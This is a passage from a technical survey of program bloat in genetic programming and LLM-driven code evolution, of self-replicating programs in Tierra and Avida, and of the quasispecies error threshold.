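Crossover bias, the most recent of the main explanations, starts from the small programs. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, gave strong theoretical and experimental evidence that crossover pushes a population towards one particular spread of sizes. When every function takes two inputs, the share of trees with n functions approaches

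(1 − 2p) · C(2n + 1, n) · (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ · pⁿ

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n + 1, and p depends on the mean size. For a mean of 21 nodes, p is about 0.38. About 15 per cent of the trees are then a single leaf, and 46 per cent have fewer than ten nodes. Such tiny programs can rarely solve anything. If selection rejected only the single leaves, the mean size of the remaining programs would be 24.4. Crossover would then produce a new supply of tiny programs, and the process would repeat. Dignum and Poli accordingly locate the roots of bloat in the repeated sampling of short programs.

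The evidence does not favor a single explanation. Walter Tackett tested the protection explanation with a less destructive form of crossover, which should have made protective code less valuable, but he found no reduction in growth. By contrast, *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) found that unused code gave programs an advantage when each program could be mutated only once. The advantage disappeared when each instruction had its own chance of mutating, because extra code then drew no mutations away from the working code. Subtree crossover makes one cut per child, so it resembles the case in which unused code offers protection.

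*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) gives the most direct comparison of protection with removal bias. The task was a logic problem with six inputs, two of which determine which of the other four the program should output. In a typical run, 6,695 children of two perfect parents scored worse than their parents. As removal bias predicts, more of these children were smaller than the parent that supplied their root (51 per cent) than were larger (30 per cent). But 90 per cent of them had a root parent that was already smaller than average, and that difference in size was much bigger than the change crossover made. At this late stage, protection seems to have mattered more. Crossover bias may matter more early on, when many children are too small to do the task.

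When Langdon turned selection off, average program size rose and fell at random. The abundance of long programs therefore cannot cause bloat by itself under standard crossover; selection has to favour them in some way.

### Keeping programs small

The simplest way to curb growth is to limit program size or depth. Many systems, following Koza, discard a child that exceeds the limit and keep a copy of its parent instead. This favors parents close to the limit, because they produce the most oversized children and so leave the most unchanged copies. The population then fills up with programs just under the limit. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero avoids this problem. A limit that is too tight can also rule out every correct solution.

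Parsimony pressure subtracts a penalty from a program's fitness in proportion to its size. In the example with sizes of 10, 20 and 30, a penalty of 0.05 per node turns the fitnesses 1, 1 and 2 into 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The expected mean size stays at 20, so growth stops. But the program that was twice as fit as the others now has no advantage over the smallest one. A weaker penalty would let growth continue, and a stronger one would favour small, useless programs. The right penalty differs from problem to problem.

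The Tarpeian method gives zero fitness to randomly chosen longer-than-average programs without running them. This saves computing time but loses some good programs. Size-fair crossover instead limits the size of the inserted piece according to the size of the piece removed. Langdon found in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* that this crossover considerably reduced growth without harming performance.

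### A million generations

Most genetic programming runs stop within about fifty generations. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) examines what happens when they continue past that point. The work was modelled on Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, in which beneficial mutations were still appearing after more than 70,000 generations. The programs had to approximate the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, using arithmetic, the input x and 250 constants. Tournaments of seven selected the parents, and crossover produced every child. Only the computer's memory and a cap on program size limited growth, and smaller populations left more memory for each program.

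| Population | Runs | Longest run (generations) | Largest program (nodes) | New best scores in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 14.9 million | 389 to 3,583 |
| 500 | 6 | 111,582 | 399.6 million | 664 to 5,852 |
| 48 | 11 | 1,000,000 | 396.6 million | 3 to 2,921 |

Program size grew roughly as a power of the number of generations. In the largest populations the exponent was between 1.1 and 1.9, so a tenfold increase in generations made programs about 13 to 80 times as large. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon had earlier seen growth reach an exponent of 2 in runs of up to 600 generations.

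Fitness kept rising in the two larger populations, but in smaller and smaller steps. Nine out of ten runs with 4,000 programs came within 0.01 of the target at all 48 points, and four out of six runs with 500 programs did so at 47 points or more.

Only four runs lasted a million generations, all with populations of 48, and they found only 11, 7, 8 and 3 new best scores. In one of them, the best program from generation 19 onwards ignored its input and always returned about 0.077. Earlier programs had come close to the target at more points, but they died out because their average error was larger. A small population can still improve very late. Another run of 48 programs found its last improvement in generation 752,071, in a tree of 13 million nodes, and the new score spread through the population within four generations.

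The programs did not always grow, either. In one run the population converged on a good five-node program, which crossover could copy intact, and more than 90 per cent of the trees stayed at that size.

### The working core

The six-input logic problem has only 65 possible scores, so perfect programs appeared early and selection could not improve on them, but the trees kept growing. By generation 4,000 of one run, they ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet the code that affected any program's output occupied just 721 positions around the root. Almost all the programs shared 82 of these working nodes.

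A ring of constants provided most of this core's protection. The expression "A and not A" is always false, and if A is a subtree of 10,000 nodes, most changes inside it leave the answer false. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6 per cent of children differed from their parent only in code beneath such a constant. In a population of 500, that is about 498 children per generation, of which an average of 1.9 had a lower score. Among the other two children, an average of 0.8 had a lower score.

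Langdon argued that this protection eventually removes the cause of growth. If a population of N programs has cores of k nodes in trees of L nodes, about N · k / L crossovers hit a core in each generation. When L exceeds N · k, fewer than one such crossover is expected per generation. Most generations then have no failures for selection to remove, and program size drifts. With 500 programs and an average core of 497 nodes, the threshold would be about 250,000 nodes. Langdon tested the idea on populations of 50, for which the estimate was 25,000. The trees grew to millions of nodes and then shrank, and the median of the average size was 42,507. The estimate was therefore roughly right as a typical size, but not as an upper limit.

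### Why deep changes have no effect

Most functions in a deep program lose information, and evolved constants are an extreme case of this. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so replacing one with the other doesn't change what the next node receives. Multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other input is. A change deep in the tree has to pass through every function between it and the root to affect the program's output, and any of those functions may cancel it.

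Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often an error inside an evolved program fails to change its output. Populations of 50,000 programs evolved for 1,000 generations to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, and Langdon took one program tree from each of ten runs. For every node and every test case, Langdon replaced the node's value with a random integer while the program ran. The output did not change in 99.7 per cent of 9.7 million trials. Adding 1 to the value instead gave nearly the same result, because multiplying by zero removes an error of any size.

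The chance that a disturbance survives falls exponentially with the number of levels it has to cross, by 18 to 28 per cent per level, so only about 0.1 to 2 per cent of disturbances survive 20 levels. In the smallest tree, which had 33 levels, 7.5 per cent of the nodes could affect at least one output, compared with 0.03 per cent in a tree with 485 levels. The experiment altered values rather than code, but a crossover deep in a tree can affect the output only through the values it passes upwards.

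This is why a large evolved program has very high mutational robustness, meaning that it usually still works after random changes to its code. The same property lowers its evolvability, which is how readily random changes produce better variants, because a change whose effect never reaches the output cannot improve it. Selection cannot act on these deep changes, so potentially useful ones drift along with useless ones. Useful changes remain possible near the root, but as the tree grows, a shrinking share of random cuts falls there.

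Silent code could still be raw material for later adaptations, as *The Struggle for Existence* suggests. The late improvements in the polynomial runs also show that deep programs can still improve. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs written as lists of instructions instead of trees. Their task was to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The runs reached 100,000 generations and programs of 4 million instructions, and typically produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages. Almost all the instructions moved information between storage locations without losing any. Long, fit programs were nevertheless robust to crossover and mutation, so this robustness is not limited to trees.

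One possible remedy, proposed in *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021), is to build large systems from many shallow programs side by side, with most of the code within 10 to 100 levels of the environment that determines fitness. Moving crossover points closer to the root would be simpler, but it would leave most of a large program unable to adapt.

### When language models write the variants

Evolved code can still grow in newer systems, where a large language model reads a program and writes the next version. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found on three classes of problem that models tend to write more complex code as the prompting goes on, and that the added complexity sometimes hurts performance. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) tells the model how many lines it may write. Because models sometimes exceed this limit, the system also considers code length when selecting survivors.

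*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, covering 121 runs with five language models, each run lasting 100 rounds. On mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, the ratio was typically about 1.0. Programs grew far more in Langdon and Banzhaf's runs, but the lines of descent there were also far longer. On the mathematical tasks, a median of only six steps separated the starting program from the best one. A ratio of 1.33 over six steps is about 5 per cent growth per step, which would make a program more than 100 times as long after 100 steps, although nobody has shown that growth would continue at that rate.

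Not all of this growth is bloat, since scores rose as well. But on the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical constants. In 13 of 15 cases this matched or beat the best score of the whole run, which suggests that the code added later often contributed little. About 30 per cent of the lines that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, so a run can rewrite a lot of code without making the program longer.

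The older explanations apply only partly when a language model makes the edits. Crossover bias and removal bias both depend on swapping random subtrees, which a language model does not do. The protection explanation assumes that changes land at random. A model can read the code and choose what to edit, so unused lines should shield the working ones less. The counting argument, that there are many more ways to lengthen a working program than to shorten it, does not depend on crossover and could still apply. But the competitive programming results are evidence against any general pressure to grow.

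Language models can also make programs longer by adding more code than they delete, even when selection does not depend on size. Standard crossover rules out this cause of growth. Comparing each child's length with its parent's before selection acts would separate this effect from those of selection. Pelleriti and colleagues' records include every program and its parent, so they could be used for this test.

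## What evolves when programs must copy themselves?

In genetic programming, an outside routine copies the programs, so a tree of a million nodes reproduces as readily as a tree of five. A self-replicating program has to execute several instructions for each instruction it copies, so extra length delays its offspring. Mutations can also change its copying code, making it faster or making it copy the wrong thing.

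Work on such programs began in 1990 with Steen Rasmussen's Core World. It was inspired by Core War, a game in which programs try to shut one another down in a shared computer memory, and the most successful programs copied themselves. Rasmussen introduced mutations by adding a copy command that sometimes wrote a random instruction. But the programs soon copied code into one another until no working self-replicator was left, as Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida*, a chapter on a later system of the same name.

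### How Tierra works

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, got round this problem the following year with a system called Tierra. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how Tierra's programs share one region of memory, called the soup, which holds about 60,000 instructions. To reproduce, a program requests a free block of memory and copies itself there. Other programs can read and run its code, but they can't write to the blocks it holds. When the copy is complete, the parent executes a divide instruction, which gives the offspring its own processor.

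The programs run on a simulated computer, partly so that they can't spread to real machines and partly because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Ray gave Tierra only 32 instructions, each five bits long, so that flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction.

Ordinary code also refers to places in memory by number, and the numbers become wrong when code shifts. Tierra instead uses templates, an idea Ray took from the way molecules bind to complementary shapes. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing except serve as markers, written here as 0 and 1. If a jump instruction is followed by 0001, the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110, and the program continues from there. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions each way, and it can go past the edge of the program and end inside a neighbouring one.

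A routine called the slicer gives each program in turn a short slice of processor time. The experimenter decides how the size of a slice depends on the program's length. Another routine, the reaper, starts removing programs from the top of a queue when the memory is about 80 per cent full. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up a place when one of its instructions fails, unless the program ahead has made more errors. Old and faulty programs therefore tend to be removed first.

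Variation comes from three kinds of error. The system flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions occasionally execute incorrectly too, so that a command to add one adds two or nothing. Selection is implicit because nobody scores the programs.

### From the ancestor to the parasite

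Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, to test the system, and it can only copy itself. It has 80 instructions, of which 48 are markers. The template 1111 marks its beginning and 1110 its end. The ancestor finds both, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory that size. It then calls a copying routine, marked 1100, which copies one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions. Later ones take 813 because the program does not measure itself again.

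One ancestor and its descendants fill the memory by the time the system has executed about 400,000 instructions. The first mutants are 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, because a flipped bit can only change one instruction into another. But a mutation in a template can make a program measure itself wrongly, and its offspring may then be shorter or longer. Programs of 79 instructions arose this way, as did much shorter ones.

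A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. Instruction 42 is part of the template 1100, which marks the copying routine. If its bit flips, the template becomes 1110, which is also the end marker. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring with only those 45, which don't include the copying routine.

The short program can still reproduce if it has a suitable neighbour. When it calls the copying routine, the search for 1100 continues past its own boundary and finds the template in a nearby program. The short program's processor then runs the neighbour's routine, which copies the short program because the processor's registers hold that program's address and length. The short program is a parasite and the neighbour is its host. The host keeps its own memory and processor time, so the parasite does not harm it directly. But the two compete for space,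 and the parasite reproduces faster because it has only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions of a run.

The parasite's advantage disappears when hosts are rare. Most parasites are then too far from a copying routine, so their calls fail and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. As the parasites die, the hosts recover. Ray found that with mutation switched off, the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely, their numbers rising and falling in cycles like those of predators and prey.

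### Resistance and counter-attack

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. Programs of this length dominated some runs for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions overcame this resistance. One descended directly from the 45-instruction type, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. It could coexist with a host that had resisted 14 other parasites of the same length.

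Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. One of these hyper-parasites had 80 instructions and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. An ordinary host's copying routine returns control to the program that called it. The hyper-parasite's routine instead jumps to its own reproduction code and measures the hyper-parasite again, storing the hyper-parasite's address and length in whichever processor is running the code. If that processor belongs to a parasite, it makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

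The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved to depend on one another. One 61-instruction type could reproduce only if a similar program lay just before it in memory, because one of its jumps passed through the end of that neighbour. Sharing jumps this way helped these programs manage with shorter templates. Then 27-instruction cheaters evolved, which sat between two cooperating programs and took control of the processor as it passed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

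Parasites also helped maintain variety. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting community, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

Ray stressed that nobody had programmed these relationships into Tierra. That is true of the parasites and their opponents, but Tierra's memory rules made them possible. If programs had been unable to run one another's code, or if template searches had stopped at a program's edge, the 45-instruction mutant could not have copied itself.

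### Why short programs won

If every slice of processor time is equally long, a program with half as many instructions to copy can reproduce about twice as fast. Under these conditions, the shortest self-replicating program that evolved had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles for its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. It was 5.75 times as fast, a factor of about 3.6 from being shorter and 1.6 from using fewer cycles per instruction copied. Runs that differed only in their random numbers ended at different minimum lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions, and running them longer produced no shorter programs. Chance evidently led some runs to programs that no small change could shorten.

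The selection for short programs came from the slicer. Ray ran Tierra with slices proportional to program length, which removed the direct advantage of being short. Programs stayed at 80 to 90 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions.

In one such environment, a program's slice of processor time depended on how much memory it held, whether or not it used that memory. After the system had executed 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that requested 72 memory locations for each offspring. This doubled its processor time without giving it more code to copy.

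The same program had an intricate copying loop. The ancestor's loop copied one instruction, checked whether any were left and jumped back to the start, which took ten cycles. The evolved loop copied three instructions in each pass, so it checked and jumped less often and took only six cycles per instruction. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling. Implicit selection can therefore produce complicated code, but in this case all the complexity went into making copying faster.

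### How Avida works

In 1992 the physicist Chris Adami, then at the California Institute of Technology, began using Tierra to evolve programs that could calculate. He monitored the numbers that programs read and wrote, and gave extra processor time to any program whose output was the sum of two of its inputs. The method worked for simple tasks, but Tierra was difficult to control and measure. In 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started work on Avida, which they designed for experiments. Adami told O'Neill (*Digital Evolution*, 2003) that the most important difference from Tierra was that Avida could reward programs for interesting computations.

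An Avida program, usually called an organism, has its own virtual processor and memory. To reproduce, it extends its memory, copies its genome there one instruction at a time, and then splits off the new part. Avida also uses templates, but an organism searches for them only in its own memory. A mutant without a working copying loop therefore cannot use a neighbour's, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise.

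Organisms occupy the cells of a grid. In the usual set-up, each newborn goes into a randomly chosen cell next to its parent, or into the parent's own cell, and replaces any organism already there. A value called merit determines how fast each organism's processor runs. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time, so it reproduces twice as fast if both need the same number of instructions to do so.

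Selection in Avida is partly implicit and partly imposed by the experimenter. Nobody ranks the organisms or chooses which ones to copy, and an organism that calculates perfectly but cannot copy itself leaves no descendants. But the experimenter chooses which tasks are rewarded and how much running time each one earns.

### The evolution of a complex task

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how evolution can produce a function that needs many parts. The organisms received strings of 32 bits and could earn running time by performing any of nine logic tasks on them. The hardest task, EQU ("equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. For 1100 and 1010, the correct output is 1001. An organism earned a reward only if all 32 bits were right, and it could earn each reward only once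 in its life.

The instruction set contained 26 instructions, and the only logical one was nand, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Each of the nine tasks required one or more nands, along with instructions that move data. The reward for a task depended on the minimum number of nands it needed, and doubled with each additional one.

| Tasks | Fewest nands needed | Running speed multiplied by |
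|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply together, so an organism that performs all nine tasks runs about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performs none.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but not perform any task. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 for copying and 35 that did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one during copying, and each copy had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. For the ancestor, this comes to an average of 0.225 mutations per copy. A run lasted about 15,900 generations, where a generation is the time the ancestor needed to reproduce.

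EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46 per cent) when all the tasks earned rewards. Lenski and colleagues then tried the 36 reward schemes that leave out one or two of the eight simpler tasks, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34 per cent). The lower rate could be due to chance, but the missing rewards may also have made EQU somewhat harder to reach.

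EQU evolved in none of 50 populations when it was the only task that earned a reward. An average of 21.5 million different genotypes appeared in each of these populations, compared with 12.2 million when every task earned a reward, so the failures were not due to a lack of opportunities. Rewarding simpler tasks clearly made a large difference, but EQU might still evolve without those rewards, since zero successes in 50 populations is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

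In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of them with an instruction that does nothing destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler tasks, so selection had been preserving many of the instructions needed for EQU before any organism could perform it.

The 23 populations reached EQU by different routes, which took from 51 to 721 steps. A step is a generation in which an offspring on the successful line differed genetically from its parent. Immediately before EQU appeared, the organisms on these lines performed four to eight of the eight simpler tasks, but no task was common to all 23 lines.

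### Steps that did harm

The line of descent in the detailed case took 111 steps to reach EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Fifteen of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent and may have spread by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations that came soon afterwards. Two lowered it by more than half.

One of those two was step 110, which destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this genotype. The next mutation produced EQU and destroyed AND. By the reward table alone, losing NAND halved the organism's running speed, and gaining EQU while losing AND multiplied it by eight, so the two steps together made it four times as fast. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform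 EQU, so the mutation had been necessary in that genome.

In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. The mutation that produced EQU usually damaged something else, and in 20 of the 23 populations it would have lowered fitness if EQU had earned no reward.

The population geneticists Barton and Zuidema (2003) found the harmful steps less surprising, noting that drift and hitchhiking should both establish some harmful mutations in a population of 3,600 that reproduces without crossover. They also estimated how often a pair of mutations should arise when the first is harmful and the second makes the pair beneficial. A variant that lowers fitness by a proportion s lasts about 1/s generations, so if the mutation rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the pair arises at a rate of roughly μ₁μ₂/s.

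In Avida, a particular instruction changes into another particular instruction about once in every 10,000 copies. Two specific changes, the first of which halves fitness, arise together about twice in every 100 million copies. A run involves roughly 57 million copies, so each such pair should arise about once per run. If mutation were a thousand times rarer, the pair would take about a million runs to arise. As Barton and Zuidema observed, most real organisms have much lower mutation rates at each site, which limits how far this result applies to them.

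Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) later tested whether harmful mutations help adaptation overall. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, they compared ordinary Avida populations with populations in which they blocked every harmful mutation. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements they could not have reached otherwise.

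### Did the rewards build in the path?

The main objection to the 2003 experiment is that the experimenters put the path to EQU into the reward table. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic* (Ewert, Dembski and Marks, 2009) called the rewards for simpler tasks "stair steps" and treated them as information that the experimenters supplied to the search. It reported that Avida performed worse without these steps, and that a simple search with the same prior knowledge found the target in far fewer instructions. Ewert, Dembski and Marks advocate intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved and must come from a designer.

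Lenski and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that they "stacked the deck". They replied that, under evolutionary theory, complex features must build on simpler ones that were already useful, and that the populations rewarded only for EQU had tested this point. Ewert argued in 2014 that Avida's developers had picked features that could evolve and had simply assumed that realistic cases are similar. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a polemical blog post, answered that a test of a theory must include the conditions that matter under the theory, and that nature is full of fitness gradients.

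The reward table specified outputs but not the programs that produced them, which came from mutation and selection. Each of the 23 populations evolved a different program for EQU, and none matched the 19-instruction version that the experimenters had written by hand. The table also cannot explain why some lineages had to pass through a large loss of fitness.

EQU also bears on an intelligent design argument about "irreducible complexity", the biochemist Michael Behe's term for a system that stops working if any one of its parts is removed. The first program to perform EQU in the detailed case depended on each of 35 instructions, yet it evolved, because many of those instructions had previously been useful for other tasks.

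Ewert's question about realistic cases is harder to dismiss. The experiment shows what can happen when useful intermediate steps exist, but it cannot show how often they exist for animal organs or for programs an engineer might want. The blog's remark that nature is full of gradients does not establish that a gradient leads to any particular feature. Lenski himself told O'Neill that mutation and selection can produce quite complex features provided that the environment also favours some of the transitional forms.

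The size of the rewards also affects which tasks evolve. Even the easiest task doubled an organism's running speed, an enormous advantage by biological standards. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, gave all nine tasks the same smaller reward. When each task raised fitness by 7.5 per cent or less, none evolved, and organisms that could already perform tasks lost the ability. At around 20 per cent, about half the tasks evolved.

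These thresholds depend on the mutation rate. Nelson and Sanford's experiments used 0.85 mutations per copy, nearly four times the ancestor's rate in the 2003 study. At that rate, a task that depends on ten instructions in a 100-instruction genome would break in about 8 per cent of copies. A 7.5 per cent reward could not make up for that loss, however large the population. Smaller rewards might be enough at a lower mutation rate, so the experiments do not establish a general minimum reward for useful steps.

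### Rewards from other programs

Without rewards for tasks, Avida behaves more like Tierra. According to The Panda's Thumb, its organisms then compete only on how efficiently they reproduce, and their copying code often becomes tighter than the best code people have written. The populations rewarded only for EQU also moved towards smaller genomes and faster generations.

The ability to perform logic tasks still appears by chance in such populations. In 20 runs without rewards, Nelson and Sanford found that mutation produced seven of the nine tasks at least once. But NOT, the most common, never reached more than 4 per cent of a population, and XOR and EQU never appeared. Selection for copying did not favor organisms that kept the parts from which a harder task could be built.

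Parasites can also preserve those parts, even without a fixed scale of increasing rewards. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) added parasites to Avida in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. A host had to perform at least one logic task to obtain the resources for reproduction, but harder tasks brought no greater reward than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if the two had a task in common, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

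This result arose because hosts did better with tasks that few parasites could perform, and these were usually harder. An arms race in which each side simply has to outdo the other does not explain it, because performing a harder task gives no protection against a parasite that can perform it too. Switching back and forth between two easy tasks would not have protected hosts either, because the parasites evolved to perform four or five tasks each and could still infect hosts that returned to an old one.

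To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through a run, and the hosts ended up performing much simpler tasks than hosts that still faced parasites. When they instead stopped the parasites from evolving, or replayed parasite populations recorded in an earlier run, the hosts evolved harder tasks than they did without parasites, but not as hard as when hosts and parasites could respond to each other. Hosts that had evolved with parasites were also more evolvable in one respect, because single mutations that replaced one task with another were more than ten times as common in their genomes.

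Unlike Tierra's parasites, Avida's did not evolve from their hosts. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida treats parasites as a separate kind of organism, and neither kind can evolve into the other. In Tierra, where running time never depended on logic, hosts defended themselves through changes to their copying code. In Avida, Zaman and colleagues' hosts could escape parasites by changing how they obtained resources. They could obtain resources only by performing logic tasks, so pressure from parasites led them to evolve the ability to perform harder ones.

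## How much copying error and chance can a lineage survive?

In Avida, copying errors supplied the steps that led to EQU, and even some harmful errors proved useful. But selection can only spread what copying preserves, and a program that makes too many errors leaves hardly any exact copies of itself. In a small population, harmful changes can also take over by chance, even when errors are rare.

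### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit on copying errors in 1971, while studying how life might have begun from self-copying molecules. His theory became known as the quasispecies model. A quasispecies is the stable population of related mutants that forms around a successful sequence as mutation keeps producing variants and selection removes them.

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, use a version of the model with only two types. One is the master sequence, here a program of L instructions that copies σ times as fast as its mutants. The other is all the mutants taken together. Each instruction has a chance u of changing during copying, so a copy is exact with probability Q = (1 − u)ᴸ. With separate generations, the master's share x follows the replicator equation, except that only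 exact copies count:

x′ = x · σQ / w̄, where w̄ = σx + (1 − x)

The share stops changing when w̄ equals σQ, which gives

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

This is positive only if σ(1 − u)ᴸ is greater than 1, so the longest sequence that can persist has about (ln σ)/u instructions.

Suppose a program copies twice as fast as its mutants, and each instruction has a 1 per cent chance of changing when copied. The program can then persist only if it is shorter than about 69 instructions. A program of 20 instructions would settle at 64 per cent of the population, one of 50 at 21 per cent, and one of 68 at only 1 per cent. With 80 instructions, only 45 per cent of copies are exact, so the program makes about 0.9 exact copies of itself for each copy a mutant makes. Although it is still the fastest copier, its numbers shrink by about a tenth each generation relative to the mutants until it disappears.

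Copying accuracy affects the length limit more than speed does. Halving the error rate doubles the limit to 138 instructions, but at the original error rate the program would need a fourfold advantage to reach that limit. Ray's 80-instruction ancestor in Tierra was far below its limit, because at Tierra's much lower rates of copying error a twofold advantage could preserve roughly 700 to 1,700 instructions.

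The limit creates a puzzle about the origin of life, known as Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires machinery that only a long sequence can encode, but a long sequence can't persist until copying is accurate.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes an infinitely large population without crossover, in which every mutant copies at the same rate and copying rates stay fixed. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, points out that the theory's conclusions do not apply when a type's fitness depends on how common other types are. They therefore do not apply to Tierra's parasites, whose success depended on the supply of hosts.

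The model also ignores back mutations, which turn a mutant into the master again. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows that even a few back mutations remove the sharp mathematical threshold, because the master's frequency never quite reaches zero. In practice this changes little if back mutations are rare. With 32 possible instructions and a 1 per cent error rate, a given error has only about a 1 in 3,100 chance of reversing in the next copy.

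Wilke argued that no error threshold exists if some mutants die, because dead mutants do not compete with the master. His argument relied on an earlier proof about genotypes arranged in a chain, each able to mutate only into its neighbours. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that real sequences can mutate in many directions and at several places at once. They scattered lethal mutants at random among all possible sequences and found that the threshold still existed unless nearly every mutant was lethal. By their condition, the threshold for a string of 100 bits that copies twice as fast as its nearest mutants disappears only if more than 98 per cent of mutants die. In the Avida experiments described later in this section, about a third of single mutations were lethal, so Wilke's argument seems weak for such programs.

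A population can survive crossing the error threshold, because extinction depends on how many working offspring a program leaves, while the threshold depends on how that number compares with its rivals'. In an example from Bull and colleagues, the faster of two genotypes has 3 offspring and the slower has 2, but mutation spoils the faster one's offspring twice as often. When mutation spoils half of the faster genotype's offspring and a quarter of the slower one's, each leaves 1.5 working offspring. At any higher mutation rate the faster genotype disappears, but the slower one keeps growing until mutation spoils half of its offspring.

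In a model by Tejero and colleagues, selection favours the fast-replicating master below the threshold. Above it, selection favours the slower-replicating mutants because they lose less to further mutation. Tejero and colleagues therefore reject the common description of the threshold as the point where mutation overpowers selection.

### Survival of the flattest

The same thing can happen between two competing strains when neither is descended from the other. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, write a strain's growth rate as its copying speed multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that still work. If copies carry U mutations on average and a share α of mutations is fatal, that fraction is e⁻ᵅᵁ.

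Let type A copy at rate 2.0 and tolerate no mutations, while type B copies at rate 1.5 and tolerates half of them. Their growth rates are

A: 2.0 · e⁻ᵁ  
B: 1.5 · e^(−U/2)

At 0.2 mutations per copy, A grows at 1.64 and B at 1.36, so A wins. At 0.8 mutations per copy, A grows at 0.90 and B at 1.01. Their rates are equal when the number of mutations per copy, U, is 2 ln(4/3), or about 0.58. Above that, B displaces A despite copying more slowly. This is called survival of the flattest because, on a fitness landscape, A sits on a high, narrow peak where a single mutation is fatal, while B sits on a lower peak with a broad top.

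Selection can favour robustness to mutation even when all the working programs copy equally fast. A program leaves more working descendants if more of its possible mutations are harmless, so over time the population concentrates among programs with many harmless mutations. Wilke concludes from simulations that this effect becomes important when the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is well above one. For a thousand programs with 0.1 mutations per copy, the product is 100.

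### The competitions in Avida

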